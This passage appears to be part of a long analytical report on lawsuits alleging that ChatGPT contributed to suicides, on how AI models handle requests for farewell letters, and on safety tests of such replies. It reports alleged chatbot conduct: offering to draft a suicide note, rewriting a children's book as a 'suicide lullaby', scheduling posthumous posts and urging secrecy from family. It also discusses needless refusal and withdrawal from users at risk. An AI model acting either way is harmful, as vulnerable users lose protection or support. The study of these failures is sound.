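Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2025. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI on 12 January 2026, a date recorded in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1387*.

In early 2023, Gordon used ChatGPT mainly to write silly stories and jokes to share with his partner, Megan Jones, according to 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*. When he told it in 2024 that he loved it, to see what it would say, it answered that it appreciated him too. By 2025 it was answering "I love you too." After he ended his relationship with Jones, he told ChatGPT that he wanted her back. It advised against that for now and invited him to keep returning to talk.

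The man was in therapy and taking medication when his conversations with ChatGPT got worse, according to Courthouse News' report on the complaint. In October 2025, ChatGPT allegedly rewrote *Goodnight Moon*, his favourite childhood book, as a text about dying. The complaint calls this a "suicide lullaby" and says a copy lay near his body, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Sam Altman Sued*. The complaint also says he had told ChatGPT that he did not want to die. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reports the broader allegation that ChatGPT romanticised death and encouraged him to kill himself. OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and pointed to its work training ChatGPT to recognise distress.

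This is the clearest example of co-writing among the three cases because ChatGPT allegedly supplied a complete and very personal text. The copy near his body suggests that the text mattered to him but doesn't show how it affected him. The text might have made death seem gentler and so weakened a fear that was protecting him, or he might have already decided and kept it for comfort. Gordon also left Jones a farewell letter, but the allegation about the lullaby is not a claim that ChatGPT wrote that letter.

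### The scheduled posts

The third case concerns delivering a farewell rather than writing it. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes him as a religious boy who liked art and photography. His father says that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his sessions with ChatGPT.

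The complaint alleges that ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor after Habib mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. In late March he asked whether he should kill himself. On 22 April he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly complied, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

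If that is accurate, the help counts as preparation under the official definitions, whoever wrote the posts. A scheduled post goes out unless someone stops it, while the writer of a letter left in a drawer has time to change their mind.

Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, announced the suit in October 2026. The organisation says Habib had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. Both points are weak evidence that the chatbot caused his death, because teenagers can hide suicidal thoughts from their families and investigators can miss them.

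### Where the cases stand

All three suits are now part of a single proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) created it on 3 February by bringing together twelve cases, including Raine's and Gordon's. OpenAI supported bringing the cases together, while Raine's father opposed it. The order paused the cases until a judge could take over them all. By 1 December 2026, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News.

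A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, but plaintiffs suing over a service usually have to prove carelessness. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that in a separate case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features.

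That article also points out that the usual test for a defective design may not fit a language model, because nobody can trace a particular reply to a specific piece of programming. This is especially a problem for claims about writing, such as the lullaby for Gordon, which no engineer designed. The plaintiffs therefore focus on general features such as long-term memory, a humanlike manner and a tendency to agree with users.

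### What one message would have revealed

| | Raine | Gordon | Habib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged help | Offer to draft a suicide note | Children's book rewritten as a farewell | Scheduling posts for after his death |
| Conversations | Thousands over about seven months | Months of intimate chats | "A few" over three months, according to his father |
| What he told ChatGPT | He had suicidal thoughts and shared evidence of attempts | He did not want to die | He was considering suicide |
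| Themes | The meaninglessness of life | A favourite childhood book | Stoic philosophy |
| Contact with other people | ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep his thoughts from his family | He was seeing a therapist | ChatGPT allegedly alerted nobody |

In all three cases, the alleged conversations include both talk of suicide and help with a text. Habib's contact with ChatGPT seems to have been much briefer than Raine's. All three cases involve literary or philosophical material, but its role differs. Gordon's book became the farewell itself, while Habib's reading allegedly started a conversation that turned to death.

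The cases also differ in how much context from earlier conversations ChatGPT needed to recognize the risk. A request to rewrite *Goodnight Moon* for an adult would look harmless by itself, so in Gordon's case the warning signs would have been in the earlier conversations. Habib allegedly said in his request that the posts were for after his death, which should have been enough to prompt a different response.

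In Raine's case, ChatGPT allegedly made the offer. A safeguard that only classifies users' requests as safe or unsafe could miss this, because he may not have requested anything. To catch it, a safeguard would have to detect what his remark about his parents meant, or check ChatGPT's reply before he saw it. Keeping track of the whole conversation would have helped in every case, but it seems indispensable only in Gordon's.

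### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Lawyers choose which chat passages appear in a complaint, but researchers with whole logs can count what happened, including the times a chatbot responded well. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people's chatbot conversations. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model named in the suits over Raine and Gordon.

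Some of the 19 users answered a public call for people whom chatbots might have harmed, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports such people. Moore and colleagues kept only English logs that showed signs of delusions, such as a belief that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had supernatural powers. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, or labels, for things a user or chatbot might do in a message. One covers a user expressing suicidal thoughts. Others cover a chatbot discouraging self-harm, making it easier, or acknowledging the feelings behind it. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted.

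The program flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts. Two researchers checked all of them and confirmed 69.

| What the chatbot did after a suicidal message | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged the person's feelings | 66.2% |
| Discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help | 56.4% |
| Encouraged or facilitated self-harm | 9.9% |

These categories can overlap, so a chatbot that acknowledged someone's pain might also have given them a hotline number. The last figure corresponds to about seven cases among the 69 messages, which would be compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 20% if every message had come from a different person. The real uncertainty is larger because the messages came from at most 19 people, and one person may account for several of them.

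The labels add more uncertainty. The researchers confirmed by hand that the users' messages were suicidal, but the rates for the chatbot's replies depend on the program's labels. In a test covering all the codes, people rejected about a third of the labels the program assigned. The program used a stricter threshold for messages about harm, which should reduce false alarms but could also make it miss some harmful replies. It could also have missed suicidal messages, and the researchers didn't check the hundreds of thousands of messages it hadn't flagged.

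None of this shows what happens when someone asks for help with a farewell letter. The study has no code for writing help, and the instructions for its code for a chatbot restating what the user said exclude a poem the chatbot drafted for the user to send to someone else. The researchers also needed many rounds of revision to get the program to distinguish role-play from what people really meant. Screening stories and poems for real intentions would be difficult for the same reason.

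The logs also suggest that creative writing can go wrong when the writer starts to treat the fiction as real. One person spent a long time writing a screenplay with the chatbot playing a recurring character, and developed romantic feelings for it after it produced love letters. Another wrote stories about the cosmos and came to identify the chatbot with a mystical being from them. Neither account describes a rehearsal of self-harm, and a check for suicidal language wouldn't detect this danger.

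Moore and colleagues also found that conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They call this a correlation. Affectionate replies might keep people talking, or people who are already attached might both talk longer and receive more affectionate replies. Many participants went through repeated crises while using the chatbot, which the researchers take as a sign that giving people a hotline number may not work for everyone. This is relevant to OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, because someone can be referred to help a hundred times and still not accept it.

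### People who say a chatbot helped

In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion app. About 3% said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts.

Thirty people is a small share of the sample, but that is still many lives saved if they are right. They may well be right about how they felt, but the survey had no comparison group, and many suicidal crises pass without a chatbot. The survey also missed anyone who had died, and may have missed people who stopped using the app because it upset them. The students were describing conversations with a companion, not help with a journal or an unsent letter.

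There seems to be no survey specifically on whether writing with a chatbot has helped people through a suicidal crisis. Someone who gets through an evening by writing a poem with ChatGPT has no reason to sue, contact a journalist or join a support group. The public record could therefore contain many harmful conversations and few helpful ones, whether most such writing helps or has no effect.

### What a case can establish

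A single authentic log is enough to show that a failure happened. If the transcripts confirm that ChatGPT offered to draft Raine's note, its safeguards failed on that occasion, however many other people it helped. A company that wants to fix the problem can use such logs to learn which kinds of failure are possible and what led up to them.

The fact that a user died by suicide is much weaker evidence. The plaintiffs' petition to coordinate the cases cites 67.7 million weekly ChatGPT users in the United States in August 2025. If 15 in every 100,000 of them died by suicide in a year, the illustrative rate used earlier for suicide notes, there would be about 10,000 deaths even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Many of those people would probably have talked to it about how they felt. The evidence against ChatGPT therefore has to come from its messages to them.

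We also can't tell from the number of lawsuits how common such failures are. Fortune (2025) reports that two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI on the same day in November 2025. Eight state attorneys general sued in October 2026, but Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that they share the same counsel and that large passages of their complaints are identical. These suits therefore can't be counted as fifteen independent observations. Many other failures may never reach a court because the family can't open the person's account or never thinks to look. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal intent, but to calculate a failure rate we would also need to know how ChatGPT answered them.

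It is harder still to know whether a different answer would have saved someone. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts, which OpenAI points to, make it more plausible that he would have been in danger without ChatGPT. But they don't show that the replies made no difference, since a bad reply is most likely to hurt people who are already suicidal.

A trial may settle whether OpenAI is legally responsible for Adam Raine's death, but probably not whether help with writing contributed to it. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT offered to draft his suicide note, gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from telling his family and encouraged his dependence on it. A jury could find OpenAI responsible without deciding whether the offer to draft the note had any effect.

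## How AI models are told to separate the cases, and how they do on tests

When someone asks a chatbot for help with a farewell letter, its reply depends partly on rules the developer trained it to follow. OpenAI has published detailed rules on suicidal users, but they mainly cover what people say about themselves, not what they ask a model to write.

### What the published rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave and gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule, but users can switch off a "user" rule, which is only a default. The company acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

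Under a root rule, a model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" and should respond protectively when the context strongly suggests danger, "even if suicidal or self-injurious intent is not stated explicitly". In one of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary object that could also be used for self-harm. Neither half of the message would be alarming alone, but OpenAI wants the model to express concern and mention a crisis line instead of naming shops.

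A separate user-level rule covers conversations about mental health in general. The model should acknowledge the person's feelings and gently suggest further support. It shouldn't judge, diagnose or offer unrealistic reassurance, and it "should never change or quit the conversation". OpenAI's example is a user who says they might kill themselves, with three bad replies: the model says it isn't a therapist and passes on a hotline number, talks about the good things in life, or says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject.

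OpenAI counts reflexively replying with a hotline as a mistake. Its approved reply also includes crisis numbers, but first responds to what the person said. Oddly, it includes no questions, such as whether the person has a plan or is alone.

Neither rule mentions suicide notes, fiction or poetry, so we have to infer how they apply. Drafting a suicide note for someone in danger would presumably count as enabling self-harm, since the official definitions treat writing one as preparation. Writing a bleak poem doesn't obviously enable self-harm. Someone who only wants to vent could tell the model to stop suggesting therapy, because users can change that default, but they couldn't turn off its response to imminent danger.

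The rules also apply to someone who has already written a farewell letter and only wants it polished. OpenAI lets models translate or reformat some sensitive material if the user supplies it. But this exception doesn't override other rules, so it wouldn't permit a model to improve a real farewell letter if doing so would enable self-harm.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company wrote that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". This approach may suit requests for writing, which come in more forms than any rulebook could list. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context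 to understand what someone intends, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That guidance could matter in a case like Austin Gordon's.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz quotes a new passage on requests people may later regret, such as help with an angry email. The model can mention that they may regret it and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will decide "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz takes this to mean that models should warn people and then let them go ahead. That can't be the whole policy for a suicidal user if the ban on enabling self-harm still holds, but the passage supports giving someone time to think before a letter is finished.

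Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The same is true of the older examples on suicide. It is easy to decide what to refuse when a user asks for a suicide method, but harder to decide how to respond when a user asks for help with a sad letter to a sister.

Mowshowitz describes the Claude Constitution, Anthropic's equivalent document, as emphasising character and virtue more than rules of action. This may help a model handle an ambiguous letter, but it makes the model's answer harder for outsiders to predict. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Study* (2026), Anthropic also mentions training informed by experts and "classifiers designed to recognize signs of crisis". It uses these classifiers, which are programs that sort messages into categories, to bring up support in real time. But an offer of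 support doesn't determine what the model itself should write, and a crisis message could appear next to a finished farewell letter.

OpenAI has additional principles for users under 18. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists self-harm, suicide and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour among the subjects that need extra care. Requests for secrecy seem especially relevant to writing, because a teenager may show a chatbot a letter that nobody else has seen. OpenAI applies content protections to users who say they are under 18 when they sign up, so a teenager who gives a false age could get weaker protection.

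Some US states, including California, have also passed laws on companion chatbots. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, counts two state laws that require a crisis protocol. A company with a protocol still has to decide which letters, stories and poems should trigger it.

### OpenAI's own figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 1.2 million people a week indicated a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* gives OpenAI's range for conversations about mental health as 0.07% to 0.15% of weekly users. The top of that range matches the 1.2 million if ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then. By September 2026 it had more than a billion, so the same share would now be at least 1.5 million people.

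OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* acknowledges that these numbers are uncertain because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. The numbers also don't show how many of these people wanted help with a piece of writing.

OpenAI also measured how well its models respond, with help from more than 170 clinicians and a review of over 1,800 model responses. In expert evaluations, GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired replies about suicide and self-harm than the older GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's standard after an update that October.

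The gap between these results may come from the choice of conversations. For mental health conversations more broadly, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction during ordinary use, but experts who looked at challenging conversations found a reduction of only 39%. The two comparisons may have used different earlier models, so they don't prove that hard cases improved less, though that would be unsurprising. A request for writing from someone who hasn't mentioned suicide is likely to be a hard case.

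These are all relative reductions, so they give little indication of how often a model still fails. A 52% reduction could mean a drop from 40 bad replies in 100 to about 19, or from 4 to about 2. The scores also depend on what OpenAI and its experts consider a good reply. If two clinicians disagree about whether a model should help with a farewell poem, the model's score depends partly on which of them graded the reply.

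In September 2026 OpenAI released a new test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI argues that earlier tests focused too much on emergencies and left out conversations about, for example, everyday stress or a difficult relationship. This gap matters for writing because a model that answered every sad journal entry with a crisis script could do very well on a test that contained only crises.

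### What independent tests have found

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, ran the independent test most directly relevant to writing. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 AI model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. The conversations averaged about 20 messages. The researchers used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many designed as difficult cases. Automated judges scored the models on 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

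Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they did more than older models to connect users with human support. But they would still help with creative writing when details suggested it might be about the user's own suicide. In the few cases where they gave practical help with preparing for death, they also tended to help with writing, such as farewell notes to loved ones. Transluce thinks many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the person's situation as a practical task.

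Axios describes the result more harshly, reporting that most models were too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing and farewell notes even when the user's distress should have been apparent. The two kinds of request should be judged differently, because help with a real farewell note helps the person prepare for an attempt, whereas nobody has shown that writing a story about one's own death makes an attempt more likely. Transluce calls the creative writing a grey area, which seems right.

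The researchers also found that good and bad behaviour increasingly occur in the same reply. A model may urge someone to seek support and then supply the text they asked for. This is better than supplying it without expressing concern, but the reply would pass a test that only checked for a hotline number.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how people use their chatbots, which the researchers used to make the simulated users more realistic. That makes the test more credible, but it still shows only what models write and not how their replies affect people, because a simulated user can't feel dismissed, close the chat or come back the next night.

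Even a test this large can't rule out rare failures. If the 50,000 conversations were spread evenly, each version of a model would have about 650. A version with no failures in 650 independent conversations could still have a true failure rate of almost 0.5% (the rule of thumb for the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, 1.2 million people a week would mean more than 5,000 failures. The real number could be far lower, especially since Transluce chose difficult cases.

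Transluce found that, apart from showing banners that point to resources, consumer chatbots were not generally safer than the versions of the models available to software developers. A person who asks a chatbot for a farewell letter therefore seems to depend mostly on the model's own reply for protection.

Another test, Scale AI's DistressBench, examined whether models refer people in crisis to help. In about 35% of test conversations, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised the distress but didn't point the user to a resource such as a suicide hotline, according to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026). This failure was most common in longer conversations, where the models offered sympathy instead. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), which apparently describes the same research, also reports that chatbots are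 good at spotting distress but often don't refer people to help.

When someone is in danger, leaving out a referral is a serious failure. But a test that rewards referrals can also reward a model for mentioning a hotline by reflex, and a count of referrals doesn't show what else the model wrote, as the dispute over the Raine case illustrates.

Judd and Vaz (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, looked for the opposite failure, in which a model withdraws. They tested the language model OLMo-2-32b in conversations of several messages and found that it became less likely to invite further talk as the user showed more signs of risk. This goes against clinical practice, and they warn that it could make people feel abandoned or discourage them from seeking help. They studied only one model and say only that the finding might extend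 to others. The finding also doesn't fit well with DistressBench, where models in long conversations kept expressing sympathy but omitted the referral, possibly because different models fail in different ways.

Moen collects further published tests. In one, none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. In another, a health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 invented cases of suicidal ideation. Neither result was about poems, but a system that misses suicidal thoughts when a user describes them directly will probably also miss them in a poem.

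The findings on teenagers are less reassuring. *Suicide Notes, Extreme Diet Plans* (Adarsh, 2025) lists suicide notes among ChatGPT's unfiltered answers to teens. That report predates the October 2025 update, so it doesn't show how current models behave. But *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that the group, Common Sense Media, made this judgment of the newer ChatGPT for Teens in October 2026 after finding failures in five key areas.

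Researchers have also built tests for needless refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a paper on how models respond to suicidal ideation, cites XSTest, a 2024 test suite for finding exaggerated safety behaviours. A low rate of harmful writing is hard to interpret without such a test, because a model could get a perfect score on Transluce's measure of creative writing by refusing to help with any dark poem, even when the person is coping well.

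### One sentence in four conversations

When someone types "Help me tell my family I'm sorry," the right reply depends on the rest of the conversation, even though the words alone suggest an ordinary apology. The four users below are invented.

The first user walked out of their father's birthday dinner after an argument about money. A model can write the apology, perhaps after asking what the user said and whether they want to suggest another dinner. Co-writing does little harm here, and a question about suicide would probably confuse the user.

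The second user is recovering from a severe depression and missed a brother's wedding during the worst of it. A therapist has asked them to write their family a letter that they won't send. A complete draft would do the exercise for them, so the model should help them write it themselves, for example by asking "What do you most want them to understand about that year?" It could also suggest taking the letter to the next session. If the letter moves from the wedding to how the family will manage without the user, the model should stop helping with the writing and ask whether they are thinking about suicide, because people in therapy can still be at risk.

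The third user is writing a novel in which a fisherman leaves a letter for his two daughters before he kills himself. The model can help with what he would admit, what he would avoid and how each daughter would misread him. The scene needs no detail about the method. It may also work better if the elder daughter reads the letter in pieces, years later, interspersed with her own memories, which would also make the letter less usable as a real note. If the novelist wants the whole letter and nothing suggests it is about the novelist's own life, the model has little reason to refuse.

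The fourth user has just described a plan to end their life. The apology now sounds like a goodbye, and the model shouldn't help write it. It might reply, "I won't help with a goodbye, but I'm glad you told me, and I'd like to keep talking. Are you thinking of killing yourself tonight?" The model should also ask whether the user is alone, encourage them to put distance between themselves and anything they might use, and tell them how to reach emergency help or a crisis line.

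Since the user wanted to tell their family something, the model can then offer to write a short message instead, such as "I'm not safe on my own tonight. Can you call me or come over?" It could ask which relative is most likely to answer and help the user send the message straight away. It could also help them list who to contact and what has got them through earlier nights. That list would resemble a crisis response plan, though one made without a therapist's help.

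Often the sentence is the first line of a new chat, so there is no context. In that case, "What happened?" is a better reply than a draft or a hotline number. It will seem a natural question to someone who quarrelled at dinner, and it gives someone who is planning to die an opening to say so.

Asking directly about suicide is appropriate once there is reason for concern, since research gives little reason to fear that asking does harm. The model should ask to learn what help the person needs, not just to decide whether to write the letter, because people will learn to answer "no" if that gets the letter written. OpenAI's rules on illegal activity similarly forbid models to ask about someone's intentions just to decide whether to comply, though those rules don't cover self-harm.

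### Signals that can separate the cases

No single fact distinguishes the fourth user from the other three. The following signals can help, but each can mislead.

| Signal | What might suggest danger | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The text would only be useful after the user's death | The user may hide the purpose, or it may change while they write |
| Recipient | The letter addresses real relatives and leaves them instructions | A therapy letter also addresses real relatives, and some suicide notes address nobody |
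| Timing | The user names a day or needs the text tonight | A novelist may have a deadline, and a crisis may come without a date |
| Access to means | The user mentions having what a plan requires | Many people won't mention it, and access alone doesn't show intent |
| Change across the conversation | The subject moves from an event to the user's own death | The user may start a new chat, or may have been at risk from the first line |
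| Age | The user seems to be under 18 | Age is easy to misstate, and adults can be in just as much danger |

Purpose seems the most informative signal, because it distinguishes a farewell letter in a novel from a real one. But it can be unclear even to the user. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios about a friend who had shared suicide fiction that Claude, Anthropic's model, had been writing for them. The fiction was about the friend, and it included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. When the people in a text are real, calling it fiction is weak evidence of its purpose. A model also shouldn't disregard a plan the user described earlier because they later state a harmless purpose.

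Changes during a conversation are also useful, because a model can compare how a person seems now with how they seemed earlier. This is difficult partly because ChatGPT conversations can grow too long for the model to process in full, as OpenAI explains in the Model Spec. The system then keeps the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know what was dropped. A remark about a plan, made hundreds of messages earlier, should count as relevant to a later request for help writing an apology, but the system may not keep it.

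A change towards calm is especially hard to interpret because it could mean that writing has helped or that the person has decided to end their life. Relief can also come while a crisis is getting worse, so a model shouldn't stop asking just because the user thanks it and says they feel better.

Weak signals are more useful together, as in OpenAI's example of the unemployed user. Suppose someone asks for an apology letter, mentions giving away a dog and asks which relative handles paperwork. Each of these might mean nothing alone, but together they justify a direct question. If the person says they are moving abroad, the signals don't justify assuming that they are lying.

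### What refusal costs

Judd and Vaz suggest that withdrawing from a suicidal person might do harm, but they measured a model's replies and not how those replies affected people, so the size of any harm is a matter of judgement. For someone who has hidden suicidal thoughts for months, asking for help with a poem may be the first time they have put those thoughts into words. A refusal could make them feel that the thoughts are too shameful to discuss, and next time they might disguise the request or not ask at all.

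The case for refusing depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Let *p* be the chance that the person asking is about to act, *h* the harm of helping such a person with the text, and *c* the harm of turning away someone who is only trying to cope. Refusing does less harm on average when *p* × *h* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *h*). If *h* is a thousand times *c*, a 0.1% chance is enough to justify refusing. By that reasoning, a model would turn away many people who write about death to cope with the thought of it.

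But the calculation assumes that a refusal does no harm to the person in danger. If it ends the only conversation in which they have mentioned their plan, it does them harm *r*, and the left side becomes *p* × (*h* − *r*). When *r* is as large as *h*, refusing isn't the safer choice at any value of *p*. Nobody knows these quantities, but the formula shows why "refuse or help" is a poor way to frame the decision, since declining to write a text and ending the conversation do very different amounts of harm.

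Most people probably lose little when a model declines to write the text for them. They can still write it themselves, and the assisted-writing experiments don't give strong evidence that a ready-made draft helps more than finding one's own words. Exceptions may include someone too exhausted to begin or someone writing in a second language. A model might help them by suggesting a first question or correcting the grammar of a letter about the past, if there is no sign of a plan.

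Ending the conversation, or replacing it with a hotline number, is much harder to defend. It leaves the person without the text and without anyone to ask why they wanted it. Some people have already called a hotline and found it unhelpful, or fear that a call will bring the police. A model that asks what happened last time can suggest someone else to contact instead of repeating the number.

Writing as a way to cope deserves respect, but a person's belief that it helps doesn't prove that it does. In the self-injury trial by Hooley and colleagues, people enjoyed writing about their worries but may have been worse off for it. So a model has reason to ask someone who writes about death every night how they feel afterward, and to suggest that they sometimes write about an ordinary part of their day.

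Asking also has drawbacks. Someone who has written dark poems for twenty years will soon tire of a model that checks at every stanza whether they are safe, and may switch to a system that never asks. A reasonable compromise is to ask once, believe a credible answer, help with the poem, and ask again only if something changes, such as the appearance of a date, a real name, or a line that reads like an instruction to whoever finds the poem.

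## What evidence would validate the distinction

A chatbot company could build a classifier that uses signals such as a named day, a real recipient and a change of subject to separate writers who seem to be coping from those who may be close to acting. Even if the classifier were very good at finding people in danger, the company still wouldn't know whom writing help harms, because people in danger may do worse than other users with or without that help.

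To test the distinction, researchers need to look for a differential effect, which means the same help affects two groups of people differently. The invented scores below measure suicidal thoughts a month after people ask for help with a poem or a journal. Higher scores are worse.

| Possible result | Coping, no help | Coping, help | In danger, no help | In danger, help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help does good in both groups | 20 | 16 | 60 | 56 |
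| Help does harm in both groups | 20 | 24 | 60 | 64 |
| Help does good in one group and harm in the other | 20 | 16 | 60 | 64 |

Sorting writers by risk is justified only if help with writing benefits people who are not in danger and harms those who are. If it benefits both groups, refusing people in danger takes something useful from those who need it most. If it harms both, the company should change the help for everyone. The classifier could be equally accurate in all three cases, since people in danger score far higher in each, so its accuracy doesn't show which case is true.

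A survey can make it look as if the same reply affects two groups differently when it doesn't. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 adults who had recently had trouble with their mental health and had turned to AI for emotional support. People across the sample reported benefits, but those who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported getting more replies that made harm easier and relying more on AI. The two groups may have asked for different things and received different replies, so we can't tell how the same reply would have affected each group.

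This evidence matters for the journals, poems, stories and unsent letters that could be either coping or rehearsal. A company doesn't need it before declining to draft a suicide note for someone who has described a plan, because the note is itself preparation.

### From agreement to outcomes

Evidence could support the distinction at four levels. Clinicians could agree on how to label a piece of writing, and their labels could match the purpose that writers later report. The labels could also predict how the writers fare afterward. Finally, acting on the labels could leave people better off than ignoring them.

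Agreement is the easiest to show. For *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), a psychiatrist sorted 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels of severity. Three psychiatrists then independently labelled a random 20. Their weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.94 and 0.96, and they never differed by more than one level. That is impressive, but 20 posts is a small sample, all three psychiatrists work in the same hospital department, and one psychiatrist assigned the other 496 labels.

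The psychiatrists also judged severity rather than purpose. Their written criteria put anyone who reports having written a suicide note, or who says goodbye, in the most severe category. This is reasonable for deciding how urgently to respond, but nobody can use these labels to test whether writing a note is dangerous, because they are based on the assumption that it is.

Krishnan and colleagues distinguish the harmfulness of a text from the risk to its author, and a chatbot would need to do the same. A novelist can write a very dark farewell letter without being at risk. The researchers tested an OpenAI moderation program, which companies use to detect content that breaks their rules. It separated the two lower levels of severity from the two higher ones well but put too many posts in the most severe category. General-purpose models graded severity better when their instructions included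 a psychiatrist's definitions.

Checking whether labels match a writer's purpose is harder, because only the writer knows that purpose. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 people to submit 729 of their own social media posts and say which emotions each one expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement between these labels and the writers' own, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Neither the human readers nor the models did well, though the models did better for most emotions.

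Someone's purpose in writing a letter is different from their mood and might be clearer, but nobody seems to have tested this for writing about suicide. Researchers could ask people what a text is for before they write it and again a week later, then compare the answers with labels from clinicians who saw only the conversation. Some people would hide their purpose, and others would remember it differently once the crisis had passed. The second set of answers would also exclude anyone who had died, whose answers would have been among the most important.

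### How many flags would be right

Even accurate labels can produce mostly false alarms if the thing they look for is rare. The base rate is the share of a population in which that thing is present, and the positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are truly what the flag says. If *s* is the sensitivity (the share of people in danger whom the classifier flags), *t* is the specificity (the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone) and *b* is the base rate, then

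positive predictive value = *sb* / [*sb* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *b*)].

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The first row below uses OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The second assumes that a company checks only people writing about their distress and one in ten of them is in danger.

| Per 100,000 people | In danger | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
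|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users (0.15%) | 150 | 135 | 4,993 | 2.6% |
| Distressed writers (10%) | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

With 800 million weekly users, the classifier would wrongly flag about 40 million people every week and correctly flag about 1.1 million. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where a very accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate has to come from a far more specific method than this classifier, and errors in that method would also change the base rate.

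The developers of Ash, a mental health support chatbot, have published figures from real use in *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). Clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing which ones the program had flagged, and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The program had flagged 11, including all six, so about 55% of its flags were right. Its specificity was 99.2%, much better than in the example above. But if only 0.15% of conversations had contained such content, about 15% of flags would have been right at the same error rates. The program's sensitivity is also very uncertain, since with six cases the true figure could be as low as 54%.

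How much false alarms matter depends on what the model does after a flag. Asking 37 people "What happened?" unnecessarily for each person in danger may be acceptable, but refusing to help that many people with a poem is much harder to defend.

All these calculations also count people in danger, who may not be the people writing help would harm. If the help would harm only half of the people in danger and nobody else, and the classifier flagged both halves at the same rate, the 67% for distressed writers would fall to 33%.

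### What reviews of suicide prediction found

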